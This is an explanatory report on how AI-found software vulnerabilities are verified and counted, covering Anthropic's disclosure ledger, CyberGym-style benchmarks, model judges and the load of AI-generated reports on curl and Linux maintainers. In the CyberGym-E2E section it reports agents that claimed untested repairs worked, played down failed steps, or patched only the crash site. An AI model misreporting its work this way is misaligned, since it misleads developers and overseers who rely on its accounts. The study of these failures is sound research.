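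Two people who run the same model on the same file are likely to get some of the same results, so their reports can match even if neither copied the other. Torvalds concludes that AI-detected bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret". Tarreau calls this "only 99.9% true", because luck and the user's guidance also affect what a model finds. He thinks that in rare cases the person has helped the model more than it has helped them, and the flaw may be unknown to others. But he adds that most reporters wrongly believe they have done something exceptional.

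### What a published hash can show

A company that reports thousands of flaws can't publish the details until maintainers have had time to fix them, so Anthropic first publishes a hash of each finding. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters, and even a tiny change to the document produces a completely different string. In practice, nobody can recover the document from the string or write a second document with the same hash.

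According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company writes a document for each finding in a fixed format, giving the project, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity assessments. It computes the document's hash with the standard function SHA-3-512 and lists the hash in a public ledger. When the disclosure period ends, it publishes the document. Anyone can then hash the document with the same function and check whether the result matches the ledger.

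Suppose a hash appears in the ledger on Monday and another company publishes a fix for the same flaw on Wednesday. If Anthropic later reveals a document that matches the hash, readers can be confident that it had written the finding down by Monday and didn't copy it from the fix. The match doesn't show that Anthropic found the flaw first, because the other company may have found it weeks earlier and kept quiet while preparing the fix.

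A matching hash is not evidence that the flaw is real. Carlini and colleagues point out that you can't tell anything about the files from their hash, and that they "could be empty". Once the document is public, readers know what Anthropic claimed, but a false claim would also match its hash. The hash also doesn't show whether a model or a person found the flaw.

The date also needs care, because Anthropic (2026) warns on its dashboard that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. For the FreeBSD flaw, the ledger gives March 20, 2026, but the document behind the hash contains a creation time of May 14, so the hash can't be older than that. FreeBSD's fix had been public for seven weeks by then, so the hash isn't evidence that Anthropic knew of the flaw in March. The fix is much better evidence, because it dates from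 that month and credits Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic.

The hashes that Carlini and colleagues printed in their April article are easier to date because many people read the article the week it came out. To rely on the date of any other finding, a reader needs a copy of the ledger that somebody saved at the time.

### VulnCheck's check of the ledger

In September 2026, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck counted 2,736 entries in the ledger. Of these, 2,096 were with maintainers and not marked as fixed, 202 were fixed, 191 were still unreported, 245 were withdrawn and 2 were marked as duplicates. He published the counts in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, whose title refers to Anthropic's program for securing important software. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but most of Garrity's points are simple counts.

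The dashboard had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones, but this doesn't support Garrity's inference that its true positive rate is doubtful. Anthropic explains that it may withdraw an entry from the ledger because it has retracted the finding, because the issue was already known, or because somebody edited the details, which produces a new hash and a new entry. The 245 withdrawals, 9% of the ledger, therefore include an unknown number of corrections to sound reports. The number of fixed flaws depends largely on how quickly maintainers work.

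In the ledger, "duplicate" means that a finding turned out to be the same as another of Anthropic's own. If someone outside the company already knew of the flaw, the entry may appear as withdrawn instead. So the ledger's count of two duplicates can't be compared with Samba's third or with the rates in the 2017 study, which deliberately excluded repeats by the same finder.

By November 2, Anthropic had found that many of its reported findings duplicated one another. It marked the duplicates in the ledger and stopped counting them, along with some withdrawn findings. Its total of reports to maintainers fell below the October figure, even though the program was still running. The November dashboard lists 7,349 ledger entries and 5,087 reported findings. If each reported finding has one entry, about 2,260 entries belong to findings that Anthropic hadn't yet reported, had withdrawn or had merged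 with others. The dashboard doesn't give a separate total for each group.

Garrity's complaint that the totals don't match is fair, though some of the differences may be harmless. In September the dashboard listed 421 patched findings and the ledger only 202. Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before it publishes full details, so the public entries could lag behind the total. He also counted 70 CVE numbers in one list and 82 in another, and 49 GitHub advisories against 77. Findings and identifiers don't correspond one to one. In the November lists, three advisories for the remote-desktop program FreeRDP each cover the same three findings, so one could count three findings or nine. This could account for the mismatches, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed it and should explain them.

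Garrity's most important point for novelty is that maintainers had patched 18 of the revealed findings before Anthropic reported them. Those reports weren't first, although the model may have found the flaws independently, perhaps even before the patches. Date errors might account for some of the 18. The FreeBSD record, for instance, lists the report to maintainers on March 19, the patch on March 25, and an entry called "Reported to tracker" on May 14. Anyone who mistook the May 14 entry for the report to FreeBSD would conclude that the patch came first. Anthropic has since renamed that entry "Discovered or logged", and its ledger now has a way to mark corrected patch dates.

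Still, Garrity mentions a real case in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. He expects more such collisions as findings wait for review. The 2017 study supports this, since more than 60% of the rediscoveries seen within a year, for both Chrome and Android, came in the first month after the original report. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings out of 37,966 candidates. Many of the rest may be invalid or repeats, but a flaw that was new when the model found it may be known by the time a maintainer reads about it.

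## Checking that a reported flaw is real

A report of a flaw that doesn't exist can easily look new, because nobody else is likely to have made the same mistake. Evaluators therefore have to check that the flaw is real. On a benchmark with known answers, a program or a second model can do the checking. Current software has no known answers to compare with, so people review the reports. Reviewers who agree that the code misbehaves may still disagree about whether it has a vulnerability.

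### Crashing one version but not the other

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 1,507 flaws that OSS-Fuzz found in C and C++ programs. The agent gets a description of each flaw and has to write an input that triggers it. The benchmark runs each input on two copies of the program, one from just before the developers fixed the flaw and one from just after. Both copies include a sanitizer, a set of checks that the compiler adds to the program. If the program reads past the end of a buffer, for example, the sanitizer stops it with an error report. The agent succeeds if its input crashes the older copy but not the patched one.

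By itself, a crash in the older copy shows only that the program has some memory error. If the crash disappears with the patch, the error was very probably the one the developers fixed. The rule could still accept the wrong flaw if the patch removed two flaws, or if it made the program reject the input earlier. To reduce this risk, Wang and colleagues left out cases where the developers' note on the fix described more than one problem.

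The rule also rejects valid findings. In the experiments, 759 of the agents' inputs crashed the patched copy, so they counted as failures. Of these, 35 also crashed the latest version of the program, and the researchers traced them to nine flaws that nobody had reported. In 18 other cases, the agent triggered the intended flaw but scored nothing because the developers' patch was incomplete. Wang and colleagues have since replaced the patched copies in those cases with later ones that fully fix the flaw.

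An earlier version of *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also counted a crash in the patched copy as a success. *CyberGym* reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet triggered the intended flaw in 11.9% of cases and crashed the patched copy in another 2.2%. The choice of rule therefore mattered little for that model, but it matters more for recent ones. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has reported that frontier models crash the program in more than 95% of cases if any flaw counts.

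Epoch AI also argues that CyberGym's instructions don't make it very clear that the agent must trigger the flaw in the description, so an agent that stops at its first crash may lose the point for misunderstanding the task. Epoch AI had already allowed for the 5% of descriptions it found too vague. That figure roughly agrees with Wang and colleagues' own check, in which 96% of 300 sampled cases were suitable. Epoch AI suspects that this allowance is too small and that CyberGym is essentially saturated, meaning the best models already score about as high as the test's faults permit.

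A crash also doesn't show that a flaw matters for security. Wang and colleagues let two agents search the latest versions of 431 projects without a description of any flaw. The agent using GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, which the researchers traced to 22 distinct new flaws, and the one using GPT-4.1 caused 16, which they traced to seven. The researchers call all of these flaws vulnerabilities, but a sanitizer's output doesn't show whether a project's maintainers would agree, and curl's maintainers often wouldn't consider such flaws vulnerabilities.

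### Any flaw or the intended one

A benchmark that accepts only one flaw gives no credit for other valid findings. One remedy is to accept any crash, but the security researcher David Brumley points out that an agent can then earn credit repeatedly for the same easy flaw, according to a write-up by the conference organizer AI Engineer (2026).

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) reports results under both rules. Its benchmark has 920 flaws from 139 projects. In the main setting, the agent must find a flaw without being given a description, write an input that triggers it, and repair the code. Grading has four stages. In the first three, the input must crash the program, the repair must stop that crash, and the project's existing tests must still pass. An agent that passes these three stages has succeeded. The fourth stage checks whether the repair also stops the crash from the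 original OSS-Fuzz input, which would suggest that the agent found the intended flaw.

| Agent's model | Input causes a crash | Repair stops it | Existing tests pass | Repair also stops the original crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 44.3% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 39.5% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 66.3% | 65.0% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

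Only about a third of GPT-5.4's successes passed the fourth stage. The rule for which flaws count also affects which model looks best. GPT-5.4 beats Gemini 3.1 Pro by 22 points if any flaw counts, but by less than two points if only the intended flaw counts. Opus 4.6 without a cost limit scores slightly below GPT-5.4 under the first rule and above it under the second.

Shi and colleagues count both outcomes as successes, which is fair, since a developer would want to know about either flaw. But the higher figure isn't a count of distinct flaws. The benchmark has an average of almost seven tasks per project, so an easy flaw that stayed in a program for years could count as a success in several of them.

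Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of the repairs that pass add a check at the line where the program crashed but leave the underlying defect in place, and they advise developers to review repairs before using them. They judge repairs by whether they work, because comparing them with the developers' own would have rejected many good repairs that fix the same cause in a different part of the code.

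The agents' own accounts are even less reliable. Shi and colleagues sampled 200 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 and found failed attempts in which the agent claimed without testing that its repair worked, or emphasized the steps that had worked and played down the ones that hadn't.

### Flaws that cause no crash

A sanitizer doesn't help confirm AnonVul's business-logic flaws. For example, Graylog returns the same response whether a user creates a token for their own account or for an administrator's. Only the relation between the caller and the token's owner reveals the flaw.

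Yang and colleagues therefore wrote a separate oracle for each of their 132 flaws. Some oracles compare the application's stored data before and after the attempt. Others check whether protected information reached someone who had no right to it, or whether the application caused an outside effect, such as sending a message to a listener the evaluators control. The Graylog oracle reports success only if an unauthorized user obtains a working token that belongs to someone else.

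Each oracle also had to pass a test like CyberGym's. It had to trigger when the researchers ran their own proof of concept on the vulnerable version, and not trigger on the patched one. The researchers then read the records of all the agents' attempts and found no case where an oracle was wrong. This is good evidence that the oracles are accurate, though the researchers were checking oracles they had built themselves and acknowledge that they may have missed errors.

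The agents misjudged their own results much more often. Yang and colleagues attributed 14% of the failed attempts in the main evaluation to such misjudgments. MiniMax M2.5, testing an application called UnoPim, took the web server's normal status code as proof that it had broken in, even though the pages displayed a message that it was unauthorized. Other agents triggered a real effect but dismissed it.

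Each oracle checks for a single known flaw, so it misses any others, such as the four defects GPT-5.4 found in Gitea. A sanitizer can detect a memory error that nobody expected, but an oracle for one access rule can't detect a breach of another. Such oracles therefore can't confirm new flaws in current software, where nobody knows in advance which rule the application breaks.

### Using a model as the judge

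Sanitizers and oracles need an attack they can run, but many tools that search for flaws produce only a written report. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade such reports. Their benchmark has 95 published flaws found by AISLE, the security company where the researchers work. A scanner built on a small, cheap model reads the files that contain each flaw and reports what it finds. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, then compares each report with the official description of the flaw.

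The judge checks whether a report describes the same code path, root cause, attack conditions and harm as the known flaw. It labels each report "match", "partial", "no match" or "insufficient evidence", and only a match counts. A report can't score just by naming the right file or type of error. The best scanner found 65 of the 95 flaws in four passes.

No person has checked the judge's verdicts, so its error rate is unknown. The judge is an OpenAI model, and although it isn't told which model wrote a report, Simecek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still favor the style of other OpenAI models. The best scanner, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, found only three more flaws than the runner-up, which used DeepSeek V4 Flash and found 62. A slight bias toward OpenAI's style could account for that difference.

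A report that matches no listed flaw may be wrong, or it may describe a real flaw missing from the list. Simecek and colleagues don't call these reports false positives, and they calculate recall but not precision. On average, the scanners produced between three and four distinct findings for every listed flaw they found. If all the unmatched findings were errors, precision would be roughly a quarter, but nobody knows how many are real.

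The scanner also uses a model to discard weak findings before the judge sees them, and some of the discarded findings were correct. Simecek and colleagues retrieved 645 findings that the full triage rejected but a shorter version would have kept. The judge matched 70 of them, about one in nine, to listed flaws. The full triage still did slightly better overall because it restored some findings that the first review had rejected. A filter like this can raise precision while discarding real flaws, and someone who sees only the findings that pass can't tell how many real flaws it discarded.

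### Anthropic's pipeline

The most detailed published figures on human review come from Anthropic's search of open-source software. Claude first produces candidates, which Anthropic defines as "every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis". Six outside security firms then review some of the candidates. They try to reproduce the problem, assess its severity and, if it is real, write a report for the maintainers.

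| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside firms reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Findings that the firms judged valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reports to maintainers after this review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reports to maintainers without it | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Findings that maintainers patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic's May announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives slightly different figures and covers only findings that Claude had rated high or critical. Of 1,752 such findings, reviewers judged 1,587 valid (90.6%) and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical (62.4%). Outside firms did nearly all of these reviews, and Anthropic did the rest. The table's 90.8% covers all severity levels, so it is the better figure to compare with November's 94.2%.

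Claude's findings may have become more reliable between the two dates, since the November total includes findings from newer models as well as Mythos Preview. But the rate rose only slightly, and most of the increase came after September, when Garrity quotes a rate of 91.4%. By November, Anthropic had also removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings from its totals, which could have changed the rate by itself.

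Anthropic relies on the firms for its count of "true positives" and learns the maintainers' opinion only after they have received the report, so the count includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers won't fix. A maintainer might decline to fix a real flaw because the project never promised to protect against that kind of attack, or because programs rarely reach the faulty code. Anthropic says the firms can also wrongly confirm or reject a flaw.

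Anthropic describes the number of patches as a more reliable but slow measure of impact. A patch is good evidence that a defect was real, but weaker evidence that the defect was a vulnerability, because maintainers also patch ordinary bugs.

Most of the reports that maintainers received didn't go through this review, so the 94.2% figure doesn't describe the typical report they received. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 findings straight to maintainers, 63% of all those it had reported, and the dashboard warns that these may contain false positives. Anthropic said in May that it did this at the maintainers' request, but the November dashboard lists such requests as only one of the reasons. Maintainers also hadn't seen most of the findings that the 94.2% does describe, because Anthropic had passed on fewer than a third of the 6,009 valid ones. Anthropic blames limited capacity, although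 some of the 6,009 will be duplicates that didn't need to be sent.

### How the choice of findings affects the rate

By November the firms had reviewed 17% of the candidates. Anthropic gives priority to high and critical findings, so these weren't a random sample. In May, Claude had rated 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates high or critical, and reviewers had examined 28% of those. Subtracting these figures from the May totals suggests that reviewers had examined only about 150 of the other 16,800, or less than 1%.

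Reviewing only the candidates that come with a crash can greatly overstate the share that are valid. Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidates. For 200 of them it has a crash that anyone can reproduce, and 95% of these are valid. The other 800 are based only on reading the code, and 40% of these are valid. Reviewers who examine only the first group will report that 95% are valid, but the rate for all 1,000 is 51%.

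Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether its candidates are like this. In the May figures, about 94% of the roughly 150 lower-rated findings that reviewers examined were valid, which gives little sign that lower-rated findings are worse. But those were a tiny share of the lower-rated candidates, and somebody presumably chose them for a reason. Based on the November totals alone, the overall rate could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the unreviewed candidates were valid, to 99%, if all of them were.

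In May, Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 candidates that Claude had rated high or critical, and concluded that the model was on track to have found nearly 3,900 flaws of that severity. This estimate is reasonable if the reviewed findings were typical of the 6,202, but too high if the reviewers began with the best-documented ones.

### What curl's maintainers accepted

The firms can establish that a flaw exists, but a project's maintainers decide whether to treat it as a vulnerability. On May 6, 2026, curl's maintainers received a report from someone who had run Mythos Preview on curl's code. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", but *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) points out that the model itself had confirmed them. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, classed another as just a bug,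 and rejected three because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions. Epoch AI's count of four false positives therefore includes one real bug.

The report also described about twenty problems that the model classified as ordinary bugs. Stenberg's remark that there were barely any false positives seems to refer to these bugs, since it follows his account of them. This evidence suggests that the model was good at finding defects in curl but much worse at judging which ones were vulnerabilities, although five cases is a very small sample.

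Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that others thought the result reflected curl more than the model. curl is unusually well tested, and earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. As in the VentiVul test set, a shortage of real flaws lowers precision, so the same model might well have done better on a less thoroughly searched program.

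In November, curl's maintainers finished reviewing a larger batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's OSS Scanner. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), they confirmed five, classed 36 as bugs but not vulnerabilities, decided three were not bugs, and found one completely wrong.

| What counts as valid | Mythos report, May | OSS Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| A vulnerability, according to curl's maintainers | 1 of 5 (20%) | 5 of 45 (11%) |
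| Any real defect | 2 of 5 (40%) | 41 of 45 (91%) |

In the November batch, 11% of the scanner's reports identified a security vulnerability and 91% identified a real defect of any kind, so its precision depends on which of these counts as "valid". The 91% figure is the better measure of whether the scanner invents problems, because the 11% figure excludes real defects that aren't security problems.

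The dashboard's standard lies between these two. An outside firm has to judge that a finding is a real vulnerability, but the finding still counts if the maintainers later say that it is outside what their project defends against. A firm might therefore have called many of curl's 36 bugs true positives. It might even have accepted some of the three findings that curl rejected in May, because the behavior they described was real. The dashboard's 94.2% is compatible with curl's 11%, but it is a poor guide to what a strict project will accept.

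curl is a strict project, and it had recently become stricter by raising its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities. Typically about 43% of the reports it receives turn out to be just bugs, compared with 80% of this batch. Part of that difference probably comes from the new threshold, because some of the 36 might have counted as low-severity vulnerabilities a year earlier. The one vulnerability in the Mythos report was also of low severity, so it too might have failed the stricter test.

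Other projects may count more defects as vulnerabilities. At least three of Anthropic's findings in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, have CVE records even though the dashboard lists them as low severity. If the same scanner found equally serious defects in Wireshark and in a stricter project, it could look more precise on Wireshark only because the two projects classify defects differently.

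There are good arguments for both standards. curl's maintainers know what behavior they have promised and how people use the software, which an outside firm may not know. But many other programs include curl's code, and their developers may not have read its documentation, so a defect that is harmless under curl's rules could still cause trouble in those programs.

Some organizations that review findings in their own code are more positive about Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, used the model to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Cloudflare's team considers the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers. The team's judgment is useful evidence because it knows its own systems, but it hasn't published the rate. Epoch AI cautions that companies like Cloudflare aren't neutral, because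 they received free use of the model.

### How severe the flaws are

Reviewers who agree that a flaw is a vulnerability may still disagree about its severity, as curl and CISA did over the cookie flaw. Garrity compared severity ratings for the findings in Anthropic's ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

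Some gap is to be expected because Anthropic deals first with the findings that Claude rates highest, which will include a disproportionate number that Claude has overrated. The 91.5% also isn't typical of Claude's ratings, since in May Claude rated only 27% of all candidates high or critical. But a selection effect alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points. VulnCheck notes that Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude's ratings were too high compared with those of outside reviewers.

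The outside firms' ratings seem to fall between Claude's and the maintainers'. In the May figures, the firms confirmed Claude's high or critical rating for 69% of the findings they judged valid. Maintainers agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high and critical ratings, judging by Garrity's percentages. The comparison is rough because the two groups of findings differ.

Security reviewers often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which builds a score from separate judgments, such as whether an attacker needs an account on the system. VulnCheck complains that the ledger gives only the final ratings. A reader therefore can't tell whether the disagreement arises because Claude exaggerates the damage a flaw could do or because it underestimates how hard the flaw is to reach.

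Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview better at judging severity than earlier models. That may be true even if the model still rates too many flaws as severe. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* states that the company generally defers to the maintainer when the two disagree about severity. By that policy, the 51.3% is the better estimate of how many of these findings were high or critical.

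## What false reports cost open-source maintainers

Maintainers spend time on every report they read, including reports of flaws that don't exist. In 2025, AI tools made such reports possible to produce with almost no effort, and maintainers began to call the worst of them "AI slop". According to the curl project's unusually full published record, its team at first wasted time on bad reports. Then the reports got much better, and the team had more work than before.

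### curl's record from 2019 to 2026

From 2019, curl ran a bug bounty that paid from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg estimated in a conference talk, covered in *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), that about one report in six described a real vulnerability before false reports surged.

Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that the share had dropped to about 5% by early July 2025. Reports averaged about two a week, but eight had arrived in the latest week. In May, Stenberg had tried to discourage bad reports by announcing that every reporter would have to say whether they had used AI, and that curl would instantly ban anyone who sent slop (quoted in Willison, 2025). At that point the project had not received a single valid report made with AI help.

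Recognizable slop explains only part of the decline. It made up about 20% of the reports, so even without it, only about 6% of the rest would have been confirmed. Stenberg often suspected that AI was involved in the other bad reports too, but he couldn't tell whether it was.

curl ended the bounty at the end of January 2026. It also stopped taking reports through HackerOne, a company that handles vulnerability reports for many organizations, and took them on GitHub instead. GitHub worked badly, and within a month Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, announced a return to HackerOne, still without rewards. The reports that arrived from March onward were different. In April Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the confirmed share at 15 to 16% and the volume at about double the 2025 rate.

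| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A fifth to a quarter of the May 2026 rate | About 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| April 2026 | About double the 2025 average | 15–16% |
| May 2026 | More than one a day | No separate figure |
| July 2026 | None accepted | None |

The May figures come from *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), where Stenberg also said the rate was double that of 2025. That implies an average of three or four reports a week for 2025, so the second half of that year must have been much busier than the first. When he wrote the summary, he was spending almost all his days on security reports, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

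In July curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month. One person emailed Stenberg a report anyway, and he ignored it. *What the bliss taught us*, a post published with *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026), says that the team felt relief within days and went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation. The CVE Program had warned curl that its rules require an answer within 72 hours for some critical vulnerabilities, but no such case came up. Stenberg thinks the pause may have been the project's best decision in a long while.

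The pause went well partly because nothing urgent arrived. On September 15, curl received a report of a high-severity flaw, the first it had confirmed since 2023. The team verified it within hours and cut two weeks from the release schedule. If the same report had arrived in early July, it could have waited almost a month.

Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November. The bounty had produced the same number of flaws between 2019 and July 2025.

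### Reports read per confirmed flaw

The average number of reports a team reads for each confirmed vulnerability is one divided by the share of reports that are confirmed. If 5% are confirmed, the team reads an average of 20 reports per confirmed vulnerability, and at 15% it reads between six and seven.

In 2025 Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each. The table uses an estimate of three and a half people for one hour each, and applies it to the volume of early 2025 and to spring 2026, with seven reports a week and a 15% confirmed share.

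| | Early 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a week | 2 | 7 |
| Confirmed share | 5% | 15% |
| Reports read per confirmed flaw | 20 | 6.7 |
| Person-hours of reading per confirmed flaw | 70 | 23 |
| Person-hours of reading a week | 7 | 24.5 |
| Reports a week that aren't vulnerabilities | 1.9 | 5.95 |
| Confirmed flaws a week | 0.1 | 1.05 |

The team confirmed three times as many vulnerabilities per hour of reading, but spent three and a half times as long reading each week, because reading time depends on how many reports arrive, whether or not they are right. The number of reports that weren't vulnerabilities also tripled. When the confirmed share rises from 5% to 15%, the number of these reports falls only if total volume grows by less than about 12%.

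The hours are rough estimates and cover only the first reading. For every confirmed flaw, someone also has to write a patch, find out when the mistake entered the code, draft an advisory and correspond with the reporter. Confirmed flaws increase tenfold in this example, so this additional work probably increases faster than the reading does.

The time maintainers spend on each report has probably changed too. Many recent reports include a working proof of concept, which makes the claim easier to test, but they also run to hundreds of lines. Fabricated reports can also take a long time to dismiss. In May 2025 curl received a report about its handling of HTTP/3, a web protocol, with debugger output. The output was fake and the function named in the report didn't exist, but Stenberg says he wasted far too much time before he knew that.

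The bounty paid a little over $90,000, or about $1,100 per flaw. At 70 hours of reading per flaw, the team's time was probably worth more than the reward.

### Filters and extra hands

When most reports are wrong, a project can save time by making it harder to send one. In early 2026, Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, began to require a minimum score on Signal, HackerOne's measure of the quality of a person's past reports. According to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), its team had received over 30 reports between December 15 and January 15, more than it could handle. Newcomers without a score could still send a few reports at first, but from February 19 they had to contact the team through a chat channel.

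According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, GitHub, which pays for vulnerability reports about its own service, now requires people to check AI-assisted findings and include a working proof of concept. In the same article, Shubham Shah, an experienced security researcher, complains that organizations now take much longer to review good reports, and he no longer expects to send his best work to some programs he has helped for a decade. Filtering reports by reputation might help researchers like Shah, but it makes it harder for an unknown person to get a real finding reviewed.

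Filters help a project much less when most of its reports are worth reading. Such a project needs more people or less work per report. Stenberg asked companies that use curl to buy support contracts so that the project could pay more developers, though he didn't expect much to change. During the July pause, when only paying customers had guaranteed help, no new company signed up.

On October 26, curl began requiring people to file reports of low or medium severity in its public tracker. Outsiders can now help judge them, check the fixes and spot related mistakes. Stenberg admits that each report takes as much work as before and that attackers get slightly more time to exploit a flaw, but he hopes more people will share the work. The team also discussed dismissing all low-severity reports, but under the CVE Program's appeals process someone else could then assign the CVE numbers, and curl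 would have to deal with them anyway.

### The Linux kernel's security list

The Linux kernel's private security list went through a similar change. It used to receive two or three reports a week. That rose to perhaps ten a week, and in the message that Willison quoted, Tarreau said the increase was all AI slop. The list later reached between five and ten reports a day. He said most reports had been correct since the start of 2026, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

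The daily rate comes to between 35 and 70 reports a week, more than ten times the original volume. By "correct", Tarreau presumably means that the bug exists. According to the Linux kernel documentation, most bugs people send to the security team are ordinary ones they should have reported through the normal public channels. A maintainer still has to read each report to find out which kind of bug it describes.

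In May Torvalds called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" and blamed duplicates above all. By then Tarreau had drafted new rules for reporters, which the kernel's documentation maintainer accepted on May 12. They deal with several different kinds of wasted effort:

- Anyone who found a bug with AI must treat it as public, which should make duplicates easier to spot. They should keep the reproducer (the kernel's term for a proof of concept) private unless a maintainer asks for it.
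- They must test the reproducer. If it doesn't work, or if the tool can't produce one, the rules advise serious doubt about the whole report.
- They should propose a fix and test it, since many AI tools are better at writing code than at evaluating it.
- They should put a short summary first, use plain text, and leave out speculation about what an attacker might do.

The documentation now also includes instructions addressed to AI tools, asking them to work on a current version of the kernel, verify the bug, write a fix and prepare the report in the required form. This may work, since Tarreau remarked while drafting the rules that the tools absorb the project's documentation well and mostly follow its instructions.

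### Figures from the bounty platforms

HackerOne's figures show that a project's workload can grow even when the quality of reports doesn't drop. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* (Rice, 2026) reports 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier. About 25% were valid, much as before. These numbers imply that valid reports rose from about 6,700 to 11,700 a month, and the rest from about 20,000 to 35,200. Organizations fixed only 19% more flaws than the year before, so unfixed ones piled up. Rice co-founded HackerOne, which sells tools for sorting reports, but his point about the backlog reflects poorly on the company's customers.

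Bugcrowd, a competitor, describes a very different month. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, its submissions more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality. Bugcrowd itself puts the increase at more than 334%, even without counting legitimate reports from people working in traditional ways. Both accounts can be right, because HackerOne's 25% is an average over a very large number of programs, some of which, including Node.js, were doing much worse. A surge can also hit one company and miss another, particularly if a few automated senders cause much of it.

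Wordfence pays for reports of flaws in software for WordPress, a popular system for building websites. In April, Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reported that the volume of these reports had increased by 453% since October 2025. Wordfence now uses AI agents to help sort them. It doesn't say how many reports were valid, so its figures show a burden but not how much of that burden came from false reports.

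Bounty programs have also closed for reasons other than slop. The Internet Bug Bounty, which paid for flaws in widely used open-source software, stopped taking submissions on March 27. HackerOne, which hosts it, said AI was helping people find more flaws and changing the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them. Node.js then lost the funding for its own rewards. *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* says that this wasn't the project's decision.

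### A misleading comment in Little CMS

The maintainer of Little CMS, a color-management library, tested whether the people sending him reports had read the code. He added the comment "This can potentially be an overflow" beside code that looks vulnerable but is safe because another part of the program has already checked the data. Little CMS's *Vibe Security Researchers* (2026) recounts that within days, people were sending him "high importance" reports of the imaginary flaw. The reports had no steps to reproduce it, and most of the senders didn't answer his replies.

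The test is good evidence that some people send alarming reports without checking them, since anyone who had tried to trigger the overflow would have failed. It doesn't show how common such people are, because he gives no count of the reports, and anyone who examined the code and found it safe had no reason to write to him. He also didn't publish similar code without the comment for comparison, so some of the reports might have come anyway because the code looked unsafe.

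The test also provides little evidence about AI models themselves. The maintainer assumes, probably correctly, that AI wrote the reports, but he doesn't know which tools the senders used or what they asked for. The false comment came from the person who knew the code best, and a hurried human reader might have believed it too. Stenberg especially likes AI tools for noticing when a comment disagrees with the code beside it. The tools behind the Little CMS reports evidently didn't do that, or their users didn't ask them to.

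### Why people send bad reports

The models were part of the problem. In 2025, a model could produce a detailed account of a function that didn't exist, as in the HTTP/3 report. Better models are also the most likely reason reports improved in early 2026, because the kernel's reports got better at about the same time as curl's, and the end of curl's bounty can't explain the kernel's improvement.

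A model's mistake takes up a maintainer's time only if somebody sends it in. When Tarreau proposed the kernel rules, he wrote that reports usually met the required standard if the sender had verified the bug and the fix. Stenberg also blames people more than AI. Finding a flaw used to take a lot of effort, which discouraged careless reports. Now someone can ask a model to find a flaw and make it sound horrible, then send off the result.

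Rewards give people a reason to submit false reports. When curl closed its bounty, it said in a document quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* that the money gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems in bad faith. There is only weak evidence that ending the bounty solved the problem. On February 4, a few days after the closure, Stenberg wrote that the change might not make much difference. The reports improved in March, but by then curl had also changed platforms twice and better models had come into use, so curl's record can't show how much each change contributed.

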